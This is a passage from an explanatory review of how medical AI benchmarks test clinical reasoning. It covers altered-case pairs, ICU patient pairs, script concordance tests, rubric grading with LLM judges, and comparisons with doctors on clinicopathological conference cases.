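Evidence from other cases also suggests that newer models fixate less. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers looked for errors in the written reasoning of 17 models and found at least one in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). Anchoring, or holding on to an early impression, was the most common cognitive bias. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The true rates may be higher, because reviewers can find only the errors that appear in the written reasoning.

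### Swapping the decisive detail in simulated patients

MedEinst, by Chen and colleagues, contains 5,383 pairs of an ordinary case and an altered case. Models receive each case separately, which allows a comparison between the two that mARC-QA lacks.

The patients come from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients. A program generated each patient by choosing a disease and then adding symptoms and a medical history to match. DDXPlus also lists other diseases that could explain the findings, with a probability for each. Chen and colleagues took 226,814 of these patients and kept only those whose true disease and closest alternative had probabilities less than half a percentage point apart.

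A language model then rewrote each patient's data as a first-person account and identified the details that favoured the true disease over its rival. It replaced those details with ones that the DDXPlus knowledge base associates with the rival and left the rest unchanged, so the rival became the right answer.

One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain that worsens when he breathes in. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his oxygen is low. Relatives have had a collapsed lung. In the ordinary case, he has had one before too, and the answer is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the answer is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

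Chen and colleagues had three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge every pair, and kept a pair only if at least two models agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs for plausibility, minimal editing and appropriate diagnoses, and approved 96.1%. If the unreviewed pairs are of the same quality, about 150 of them are flawed, too few to affect the results much.

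But the physicians only judged whether the intended answers were appropriate, which is easier than making a diagnosis. They did not diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human score. This matters for the young smoker, whose old clot makes a new one more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung the way the missing appendix practically rules out appendicitis. Chen and colleagues treat the old clot as ruling it out in their printed explanation, but a doctor would want a chest X-ray before choosing.

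### How MedEinst scores a pair

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 pairs and gets 80 of the ordinary cases right. On the altered partners of those 80, it gives the new, correct diagnosis 40 times, repeats the old diagnosis 32 times and gives some other wrong diagnosis 8 times. Chen and colleagues would report three figures:

- Baseline accuracy is 80% (80 of 100 ordinary cases).
- Accuracy on both cases, which they call robust accuracy, is 40% (40 of 100 pairs).
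- The trap rate is 40% (32 of the 80 pairs in which the ordinary case was right).

The two figures of 40% measure different things and have different denominators. In the other 8 cases, the model abandoned the old diagnosis without finding the new one, so these cases lower the accuracy on both but don't count towards the trap rate.

A model can have a low trap rate and still diagnose poorly. If it named one of the 49 diseases at random, its trap rate would be about 2%, so the trap rate needs to be read alongside the accuracy on both cases.

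### What models did with the altered cases

The last column below is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Ordinary case right | Both right | Trap rate | Altered case right, if ordinary case right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
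| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

After getting the ordinary case right, every model was more likely to repeat that diagnosis on the confounding case than to give the correct one. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, but mainly because it often gave a third diagnosis.

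Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models have stronger habits and so fall into more traps. The table doesn't support this very well. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B adapted to the altered case equally often, in 29% of the pairs where they had got the ordinary case right. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than the other two because a larger share of its errors repeated the diagnosis from the ordinary case. Each model's trap rate also covers a different group of pairs, since it depends on which ordinary cases that model got right.

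The baseline scores are low for models that do so well on MedQA, probably because of how Chen and colleagues chose the patients. They describe the ordinary cases as typical presentations, but they kept only patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost tied. If the probabilities in DDXPlus were accurate, even a perfect diagnostician would choose the wrong one about half the time. Many of a model's correct answers on the ordinary cases must therefore be lucky, and those don't show that the model recognised the pattern.

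The tie makes the results on the altered cases harder to excuse, because replacing evidence for one of two evenly matched diagnoses with evidence for the other should be enough to decide between them. The three models, serving as judges, had agreed by majority that it was. Yet the same models gave the new diagnosis in only 20% to 29% of the pairs where they had got the ordinary case right. Perhaps they can identify which details matter but don't use them unless asked about a particular disease, much as Sakib and colleagues found with false statements in patient records. Or perhaps they agree too readily when someone proposes a diagnosis and asks whether it fits. Having a group of doctors diagnose the altered cases from scratch would help to decide between these explanations.

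Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the errors by what the models wrote in their reasoning, and people checked only a subset of the results. In more than 35% of GPT-5's own errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In others, it mentioned the detail but didn't follow it up, or invented a way to fit it to the old diagnosis.

To reduce the errors, Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that lists the patient's findings, looks up evidence for and against each candidate disease, and penalises a disease if its expected findings are missing. Qwen3-32B got both cases right 11.9% of the time on its own and 19.9% with the system. This rose to 24.2% after the system learned from 853 more DDXPlus cases. The extra cases raised baseline accuracy from 55.5% to 69.5%, but when the system got the baseline case right, it was also right after the swap only about 35% of the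 time, with or without the extra cases. It seems to have learned more from them about the simulated patients than about noticing a decisive detail.

### Whether the edit caused the change

A model can change its answer after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. That rate does not show gender bias by itself, because the model also changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a single sentence without changing its meaning. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect after they accounted for this general instability.

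Random changes in a model's answers are most misleading when the right response to an edit is to keep the same answer, because any change then looks like a reaction to the edit. In MedEinst, the right response is to switch to one particular disease out of 49, and a random change will rarely land on it. Instability could still distort the trap rate. Answers should be especially unstable when diagnoses are nearly tied, so a model might drop its old diagnosis in many altered cases where a harmless rewording would have had the same effect. The trap rate would then understate how often the decisive detail had no effect. A third version of each case, reworded but with the same diagnosis, would measure how often rewording alone changes the answer.

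### Finding natural pairs in intensive-care records

Real records avoid the oddities of simulated patients, but researchers can't change one detail of a real patient and see what disease results. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for existing pairs of patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They used intensive-care patients and 200 diagnoses, and represented each patient as a list of 448 items, such as age, vital signs, blood results and severity scores.

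Yu and colleagues first needed a measure of how similar two patients are with respect to a particular diagnosis. For each diagnosis $k$, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to separate patients with the diagnosis from patients without it. They then kept the 20 items that helped most. The distance between patients $a$ and $b$ is the average of their differences, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_{20}$, on those items:

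$$D_k(a,b)=\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_{20}}{20}.$$

A numerical item such as heart rate is rescaled so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and the difference is the gap between the two patients' rescaled values. For a yes-or-no item such as diabetes, the difference is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. The distance between two patients is the average of these differences. With only three items, two patients who differed by 0.1 on heart rate, by 0.2 on lactate, and in whether they had diabetes would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 1) / 3, or about 0.43, apart, mostly because of the diabetes. Two patients can therefore have very different blood results and still count as closer than two who differ only in one yes-or-no item.

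Yu and colleagues then looked at the distances between patients who share the diagnosis. Two patients count as similar if their distance is below the 25th percentile of this distribution, and as dissimilar if it is above the 75th. This gives two kinds of pair:

- In a look-alike pair, the patients are similar, but only one has the diagnosis.
- In a same-disease pair, the patients are dissimilar, but both have it.

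The model receives all 448 items for one patient and predicts whether that patient has the named diagnosis. It gets credit for a pair only if both predictions are correct.

Scoring by pairs matters because a model with no diagnostic ability can do misleadingly well on single cases. Only one patient in each look-alike pair has the diagnosis, so a model that always answers "disease absent" gets half the patients right but never a whole pair.

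| Strategy | Look-alike, single cases | Look-alike, pairs | Same-disease, single cases | Same-disease, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "present" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The second row shows that a test needs both kinds of pair, because a model that diagnosed every patient with every disease would get full marks on the same-disease pairs.

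### Results on the intensive-care pairs

Yu and colleagues tested 13 models, including these seven:

| Model | Look-alike, single cases | Look-alike, pairs | Same-disease, single cases | Same-disease, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 36.6% | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8% | 30.0% | 48.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.7% | 30.5% | 52.9% | 29.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 60.2% | 33.4% | 50.6% | 39.8% |
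| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.1% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.3% | 30.3% | 15.6% | 28.0% |

No model got as many as 40% of either kind of pair right, and on the look-alike pairs five of the 13 did worse than tossing a coin. GPT-4o got 36.6% of the look-alike pairs right and 67.7% of the single cases in them, so it must have been right about exactly one patient in about 62% of the pairs and almost never wrong about both. Being right about only one patient means that it gave both the same answer, so in most of the pairs it got wrong, it failed to tell the two patients apart.

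Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right, so a model's pair score can't exceed its single-case score on the same pairs. Yet Mistral-7B's pair score is higher on the same-disease pairs (28.0% against 15.6%), as is Qwen2.5-14B's. Yu and colleagues define the overall robustness score as accuracy on a basic set of single cases multiplied by the geometric mean of the two pair scores, but their published values match this formula only if single-case accuracies replace the pair scores. Using the pair scores lowers the result of the leading model, a small medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, from 0.29 to 0.19, though it still ranks first.

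Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that medical training makes models more consistent. MedEinst gives little support for that, because Baichuan-M2-32B, another medical model, had the highest trap rate of all the models Chen and colleagues tested.

Most models answered "absent" too often. Across the tasks, GPT-4o identified about 50% of the patients who had the diagnosis and correctly answered "absent" for 85% of those who didn't. The missed diagnoses were partly due to how confident a model had to be for its answer to count as "present". When Yu and colleagues lowered this threshold slightly, models identified 10 to 15 percentage points more of the patients with the disease, though they would also have wrongly diagnosed more patients without it. A hospital could adjust the threshold for its own needs, but no threshold can separate two patients to whom a model gives the same confidence.

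Larger models did not do much better on unusual presentations. Between the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, single-case accuracy rose from 30% to 56% on the basic cases, but only from 31% to 35% on the same-disease pairs. All 13 models came out in 2025 or earlier, so we don't know how today's leading models would score.

### What a billing code can't tell

The answer key in SUP-MIMIC consists of diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign mainly for billing. Coders tend to record the conditions that a hospital treated or that affected payment, so a missing code doesn't prove that the patient didn't have the disease. This is a particular problem for look-alike pairs, which depend on one of two similar patients not having the diagnosis. Some of those patients may have had the disease uncoded, and a model that correctly diagnosed it would be marked wrong on the pair.

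The model is given measurements from only the first 24 hours in intensive care, but the diagnosis codes cover the whole stay. If a patient developed pneumonia on the fifth day, the answer key lists pneumonia, even though the measurements were taken before it began.

The records also leave out doctors' notes and scans, which often contain the decisive detail. One printed example asks whether an 85-year-old man with sepsis has degeneration of the spine in his neck. Doctors diagnose this from symptoms and imaging, and blood tests don't show it. DeepSeek-V3 answered yes, reasoning that nearly everyone of that age has some. Yu and colleagues list this as an error, although they label it as coming from a same-disease pair, in which both patients should have the diagnosis. Another example asks whether a patient had cerebrovascular disease, but the patient's list included a field recording that condition,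 so the data already contained the answer.

Three physicians reviewed the benchmark and agreed unanimously that the 448 items were enough for reliable diagnosis. Their ratings of how useful the individual items were also matched almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95). But physicians can agree that an item is relevant to a disease without being able to diagnose the disease from it, and it's hard to see how anyone could diagnose a worn neck from this list. Yu and colleagues report how well the physicians agreed, but not how many pairs they got right. If doctors could solve only half of the pairs from the same data, GPT-4o's 37% on look-alike pairs would look much better.

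## Tests scored against the judgement of expert panels

In MedEinst's altered case of the young smoker, a previous blood clot makes a new one more likely but doesn't establish the diagnosis. A doctor who gave exactly that answer would get no credit, because MedEinst accepts only the name of a disease. Medical educators use the script concordance test for this kind of situation. Candidates judge how much a new finding should change their minds, and examiners compare their judgements with those of experienced doctors. Experts also provide the answer keys for cases that unfold in stages and the criteria for marking open-ended answers.

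### How a script concordance test works

Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, trace the format to a theory of how doctors think. In this theory, doctors build up "scripts", networks of knowledge that link illnesses with their usual features and treatments, and use them to judge what each new finding means. Every case in the test is uncertain enough to allow at least two reasonable diagnoses or plans. Here is an invented example:

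> A 24-year-old woman has had pain in the lower right abdomen for a day. If you were thinking of appendicitis, and then found that her white blood cell count was slightly raised, appendicitis would become:
>
> −2 (much less likely), −1 (less likely), 0 (neither more nor less likely), +1 (more likely) or +2 (much more likely)

A panel of doctors takes the test individually, and their answers become the key. If $n_a$ members of the panel chose answer $a$, and $n_{\max}$ chose the most popular answer, then answer $a$ earns

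$$\frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}.$$

Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. A candidate then earns 1 point for answering +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for 0, and 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for +2. The two negative answers earn nothing. The candidate's final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

Now suppose the new finding is a few white blood cells in the woman's urine. A student might take this as a sign of a bladder infection and judge appendicitis less likely. But an inflamed appendix can irritate the urinary tract next to it, so an experienced doctor might leave the estimate unchanged. If most of the panel chose 0, a candidate who also chooses 0 earns full credit for recognising that the finding changes nothing. Few other formats reward this skill directly, though confounding cases with a striking but irrelevant finding require it. Fournier and colleagues add that 0 is not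 a default answer for candidates without an opinion, because judging a finding to have no significance takes experience.

Some disagreement among the experts is useful in a script concordance test, whereas examiners usually discard a multiple-choice question if experts disagree about the answer. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel varies are better at separating experienced candidates from inexperienced ones, although very wide disagreement is only noise. One of their examples concerns a scan for an elderly patient with a possible blood clot in the lung and a history of slightly poor kidney function. The scan could confirm the clot, but its dye could harm the kidneys, and competent doctors may weigh the benefit and the risk differently.

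Because of this scoring, 100% is not the mark of a typical expert. If another doctor from the same population as the panel answered the question about the blood count, the expected credit would be

$$0.6\times 1+0.3\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.17\approx 0.77.$$

A candidate who always predicted the experts' most popular answer would score 100%, higher than nearly all the experts themselves. A score of 68% might be close to a good doctor's or well below it, and only doctors' scores on the same questions can show which.

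The key also depends on who sat on the panel. If one of the six experts who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, the credit for 0 would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 members for important exams and warn that panels of fewer than ten are less reliable.

### How models compare with students and specialists

McCoy and colleagues gave script concordance tests to ten language models in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets, covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets were previously unreleased, so contamination is less of a worry than with MedQA. For comparison they had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives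 these scores from the published article:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or outperformed students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Their scores are low compared with the 90% or more that such models get on MedQA. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, since experts don't get 100% either, so the gap between the models and the attending physicians is more informative.

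McCoy and colleagues also found that models with reasoning training used −2 and +2 too often, and that models often failed to recognise when a finding should leave the estimate unchanged. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible in uncertain cases. The scores only partly support this. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o3, which is one, scored highest. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, calls the result for o1-preview surprising.

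More recent evidence also points away from a general problem with reasoning. Warner and colleagues included the 750 script concordance questions as one of the 19 benchmarks with fixed answers in Medmarks. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, scores improved on almost all of these benchmarks. The script concordance test is not one of the two exceptions they name.

The Medmarks ranking of May 2026 gives a rough idea of how newer models compare with each other. It ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the benchmarks with somewhat more weight for larger ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 66%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 64% and Grok 4 with 63%. Script concordance is only one of the ranking's 19 parts, so a model could lead overall and still do badly on it. Warner and colleagues didn't compare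 the models with doctors, so it is unclear whether the models of 2026 have caught up with attending physicians on script concordance questions.

### The advantage of avoiding strong answers

Specialists in educational measurement object that candidates can raise their script concordance scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, without reasoning any better. In the blood count example, a candidate who knows nothing about appendicitis and always answers 0 earns 0.5, while one who correctly sees that a raised count supports appendicitis, but overstates how strongly and chooses +2, earns only 0.17.

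Fournier and colleagues advise question writers to spread the panel's answers over the whole scale, because test-wise students will notice if most of them are −1 or +1. This helps, but choosing answers near the middle probably still gives an advantage. Partial credit tends to go to the answers next to the most popular one, and 0 has an answer on each side while +2 has only one beside it.

The words on the scale are also vague. A finding that is three times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it triples the odds of the disease, which raises its probability from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%. Two doctors could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the disease has become "more likely" or "much more likely". A model may lose credit because it uses the scale differently from the panel.

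Some of the models' deficit in McCoy and colleagues' study could therefore come from how they use the rating scale. One could test this by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1, then rescoring both models and doctors. If the models caught up, most of their errors had been in strength rather than direction. They would still lose credit for reacting to findings that the panel thought irrelevant, an error McCoy and colleagues also found. Strength also matters in practice, because a doctor who treats a slightly raised blood count as near proof of appendicitis may stop looking for anything else.

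### Naming the possibilities before the answer

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models consider the right alternatives early in a case. The study gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for health professionals. Each case unfolds in stages. The model first identifies the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, and then answers questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Many questions have several correct options, and the model must select them all. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

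The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where Rao and colleagues report failure rates "often exceeding 0.80". A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that every model got more than 90% of final diagnoses right and failed on the differential more than 80% of the time.

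Those two numbers probably come from different measures. Rao and colleagues count an answer as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list missing one disease counts the same as a list that is entirely wrong. They also report accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 90% across models for all questions combined. In their statistical analysis, accuracy on the differential was only about 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis, most likely because accuracy gives partial credit.

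If so, and if accuracy on the final diagnosis was about 93%, accuracy on the differential would have been about 72%. Suppose a question offers five diseases and a model is right about each one 72% of the time, independently. The probability that it gets all five right is

$$0.72^5\approx 0.19,$$

which is a failure rate of 81%. A model can thus be right about most of the diseases on the list and still fail four questions in five. A final diagnosis is usually a single disease, which leaves fewer ways to lose the mark.

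All-or-nothing marking can be reasonable when an answer omits a dangerous disease, such as a tear in the aorta, because the patient may die if it is missed. But an answer can also fail for including one unlikely disease too many, which might lead only to an unnecessary test. Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a tendency to settle too early on one answer. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because it combines lists that were too short with lists that were too long.

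No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would match the manual's list exactly. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, disabled web search where they could, and describe their results as a baseline. The cases were public, which could have helped the models, particularly with the final diagnosis.

To summarise the stages in one number, Rao and colleagues plot a model's scores in five areas on the spokes of a pentagon and divide the enclosed area by that of a perfect pentagon. With scores $s_1$ to $s_5$, this works out as

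$$\frac{s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+s_4s_5+s_5s_1}{5}.$$

The index rewards balance across areas only slightly, although Rao and colleagues intend it to do so. A model that scores 90% in four areas and 70% in the fifth gets an index of 73.8%, while a perfectly balanced model with the same average, 86%, gets 74.0%. The index is close to the square of the average, and squaring spreads high scores apart. This accounts for most of the "wider separation" that Rao and colleagues see between models, whose index ranged from 64% to 78%. The models rank in almost the same order by index as by plain accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

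### Marking open answers with a rubric

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain don't supply a list of possible answers, so researchers mark its replies with a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. For example, a rubric for a question about a father's chest pain might give 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for telling the family not to drive him and 5 for asking when the pain began. An answer that meets only the first two criteria would earn 15 of 20 points, or 75%.

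OpenAI's HealthBench, described by Warner and colleagues, is the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria, or about ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, clarity, attention to context and whether the model followed instructions. Two of the benchmark's seven themes are asking for missing information and responding to uncertainty, so a model can earn credit for admitting that it doesn't know enough.

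Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but a language model generated most of its conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Rao and colleagues' criticism that language models generated both the conversations and the rubrics is therefore only partly right.

One physician's view of what a good answer contains can still be idiosyncratic, so HealthBench has a subset of 3,671 conversations scored on 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to an emergency department. Several physicians validated each criterion. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%. Choosing conversations for their low scores may favour those with unreasonable rubrics, much as keeping the exam questions that models miss favours questions with wrong answer keys.

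### Tracing each criterion to its evidence

The criteria in Med Evidence Bench (MEB), a benchmark from China, are easier to check. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook that readers can look up. Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals worked on the criteria and checked that each passage applied to the patient in question, since a guideline for adults may not hold for a child.

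MEB has three levels. The simplest has 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend. The next has 852 short cases that state the clinical question and give all the information needed to answer it. The most realistic has 365 laboratory reports from real patients, including irrelevant results, and the model has to identify the problem itself.

The ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested got between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions right. They earned 29% to 66% of the points on the short cases and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. An answer with any of the listed safety-critical errors, such as altering a test result, earned no points.

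Breaking down the marks for the laboratory reports shows where the models lost them:

| What the answer had to do | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant findings | 77.0% |
| Calculate an index or score | 39.2% |
| State the rule that applies and name its source | 16.5% |
| Apply the rule to the patient | 36.6% |
| Recommend the next steps | 16.0% |

The 16.5% is weaker evidence of poor interpretation than it seems, because the models' instructions were to interpret the case, not to cite sources, and the expected source was usually a Chinese guideline. A model could interpret a report correctly and still lose these points for not naming the document. Every model scored higher for applying the rule than for stating and attributing it, so the models evidently used evidence in some answers without citing it.

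The low score for recommendations is more worrying, because patients and doctors need to know what to do next. But the rubric may have penalised reasonable alternatives here too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have earned credit. They also didn't test physicians, who might leave out many of the listed recommendations too if they had to interpret a report in a single reply.

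The models ranked differently on the two tasks. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, came seventh on the short cases and first on the laboratory reports. Qwen3.8-Max, a general model, went from third to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.19, but with only ten models this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). Even so, a hospital that wanted help with laboratory reports would be unwise to choose a model by its score on the short cases.

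### Checking the automated graders

Physicians can't read every answer to thousands of open questions, so another language model usually applies the rubric. Physicians nearly always agreed with the grader that Pan and colleagues used for their altered HealthBench cases. Zhao and colleagues ran a larger check and also measured how well physicians agreed with each other.

The researchers took three laboratory reports for each of 53 conditions, 159 in all, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to them. The automated grader and three physicians each decided whether the answers met the criteria, which came to 1,296 decisions. The grader agreed with the majority of the physicians 94.5% of the time. The researchers also compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements between those two, and found an average agreement of 92.3%.

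Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is when answers rarely meet a criterion. If only one criterion in six is met, a grader that always answers "not met" will be right 83% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and it was 0.86 for the grader and 0.81 for the average physician. The comparison slightly favoured the grader, because it was scored against the majority of three people, a more stable standard than two people and a referee. Even so, the grader applied the rubric about as consistently as a physician would.

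Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, with a kappa of 0.70 for the grader and 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians. This part of the score is therefore less certain, whoever marks it. Zhao and colleagues also checked the grader only on laboratory reports and only on answers from one model, so they could not tell whether it favours some models over others.

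To limit the risk of such favouritism, Warner and colleagues used two graders from different companies for most of their open-ended tests. They chose the graders by having people compare the candidate models' verdicts without knowing which model had written which, focusing on the answers where the candidates disagreed most. Gemini 3 Flash was good at judging whether an answer was right, but far too lenient when giving numerical scores.

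All of these open-ended tests used an OpenAI model as a grader. Among the 12 models that took both kinds of test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fifth on the questions with fixed answers and first on the open-ended ones, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from first to eighth. GPT-5.2 may write better answers, but the same pattern would appear if the grader gave higher scores to answers that resembled its own. For HealthBench, Warner and colleagues also replaced the usual grader, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their scores may not be comparable with those published elsewhere.

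### Longer answers earn more points

An answer that mentions more things has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the open questions. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points per additional thousand characters.

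The effect of length was large enough to change the ranking on the short cases. Only 1.1 points separated the models in second, third and fourth place, about as much as 190 extra characters would add to a score. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for length, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. The ranking on the laboratory reports did not change.

The adjustment is only approximate, because it applies the average effect in two models to all ten. It may also remove some credit that a model deserves, since a longer answer can include a warning that the shorter one left out. But a frightened patient may miss that warning among fifteen other suggestions, and a rubric that only checks whether the warning is present doesn't measure this.

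### When the experts disagree

A high score on any of these tests shows that a model's answers resemble those of the experts who produced the key. How much that proves depends partly on how well the experts agree with each other. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 160 chatbot answers about straightening teeth with the majority view of a panel. ChatGPT matched the majority in 33 of 40 answers and Gemini in 15 of 40. The panel members agreed only moderately among themselves, and the study warns against treating the majority view as clinical truth. Of the 68 answers that differed from the majority view, 49 raised a safety concern and the other 19 were apparently harmless.

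A majority is still usually a better guide than one expert. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time about whether an answer meets a criterion, and their errors are independent, the majority is right

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2\approx 0.90$$

of the time. A model that matches the majority more often than the individual physicians do may therefore really be more accurate than they are. This advantage disappears if the physicians all make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they learned from the same teachers and textbooks.

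In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. In 1989, a large trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. A few years earlier, a panel of cardiologists might well have given full marks to a model that recommended the drugs. Linking the criteria to published evidence doesn't prevent this kind of error, since guidelines also record what experts believed at the time, but it does make the error easier to correct. MEB records which version of a document each criterion came from, so its designers can find the affected criteria when a guideline changes, although they have not yet tested this with a revised guideline.

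## Comparisons with doctors on difficult diagnostic cases

An answer key based on expert agreement can be wrong, as cardiologists in the 1980s could all agree on a treatment and be mistaken. A key is more reliable when a pathologist has found the disease in a tissue sample, and one hospital has been publishing such cases for a century. On these cases, the leading models now do better than the doctors researchers have compared them with.

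### A century of diagnostic puzzles

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. The physician Richard Cabot introduced the conferences to teach diagnosis. An expert receives a real patient's history, examination and early test results, argues for and against the possible diseases in front of colleagues, and commits to one before the answer is revealed. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the published cases as puzzles that generally end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

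Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, note that the conferences tend to cover rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. A good doctor's first idea is therefore often wrong, which makes many of the conferences natural confounding cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, mention a patient who became intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. A doctor could be tempted to blame a toxic reaction to antibiotics.

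*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of testing computers on such cases to a 1959 paper by Ledley and Lusted, and reports that developers have since tested every type of diagnostic program on the conferences. In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers ran a program called Internist-1 on 19 conferences with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25, a team of hospital doctors found 28, and the experts who had presented the cases found 35.

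The conferences suit this purpose because each case has a definite answer, no list of options, and a published attempt by an expert.

### Results with the whole case in view

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the opening part of 143 case conferences published between 2021 and 2024. The correct diagnosis was on the model's list in 78% of cases and first in 52%. Doctors had attempted 101 of the cases in an earlier study, and the model did better than they did on that set. Two physicians judged its choice of next test correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. The model's lists look better than the early differentials that Rao and colleagues marked, partly because Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as correct if it contained the right disease, whatever else was on it.

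Buckley and colleagues turned the conferences into a benchmark called CPC-Bench. Its diagnostic questions use 377 cases from 2015 to early 2025. In the first version of their paper, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of these cases and outperformed a group of 20 doctors.

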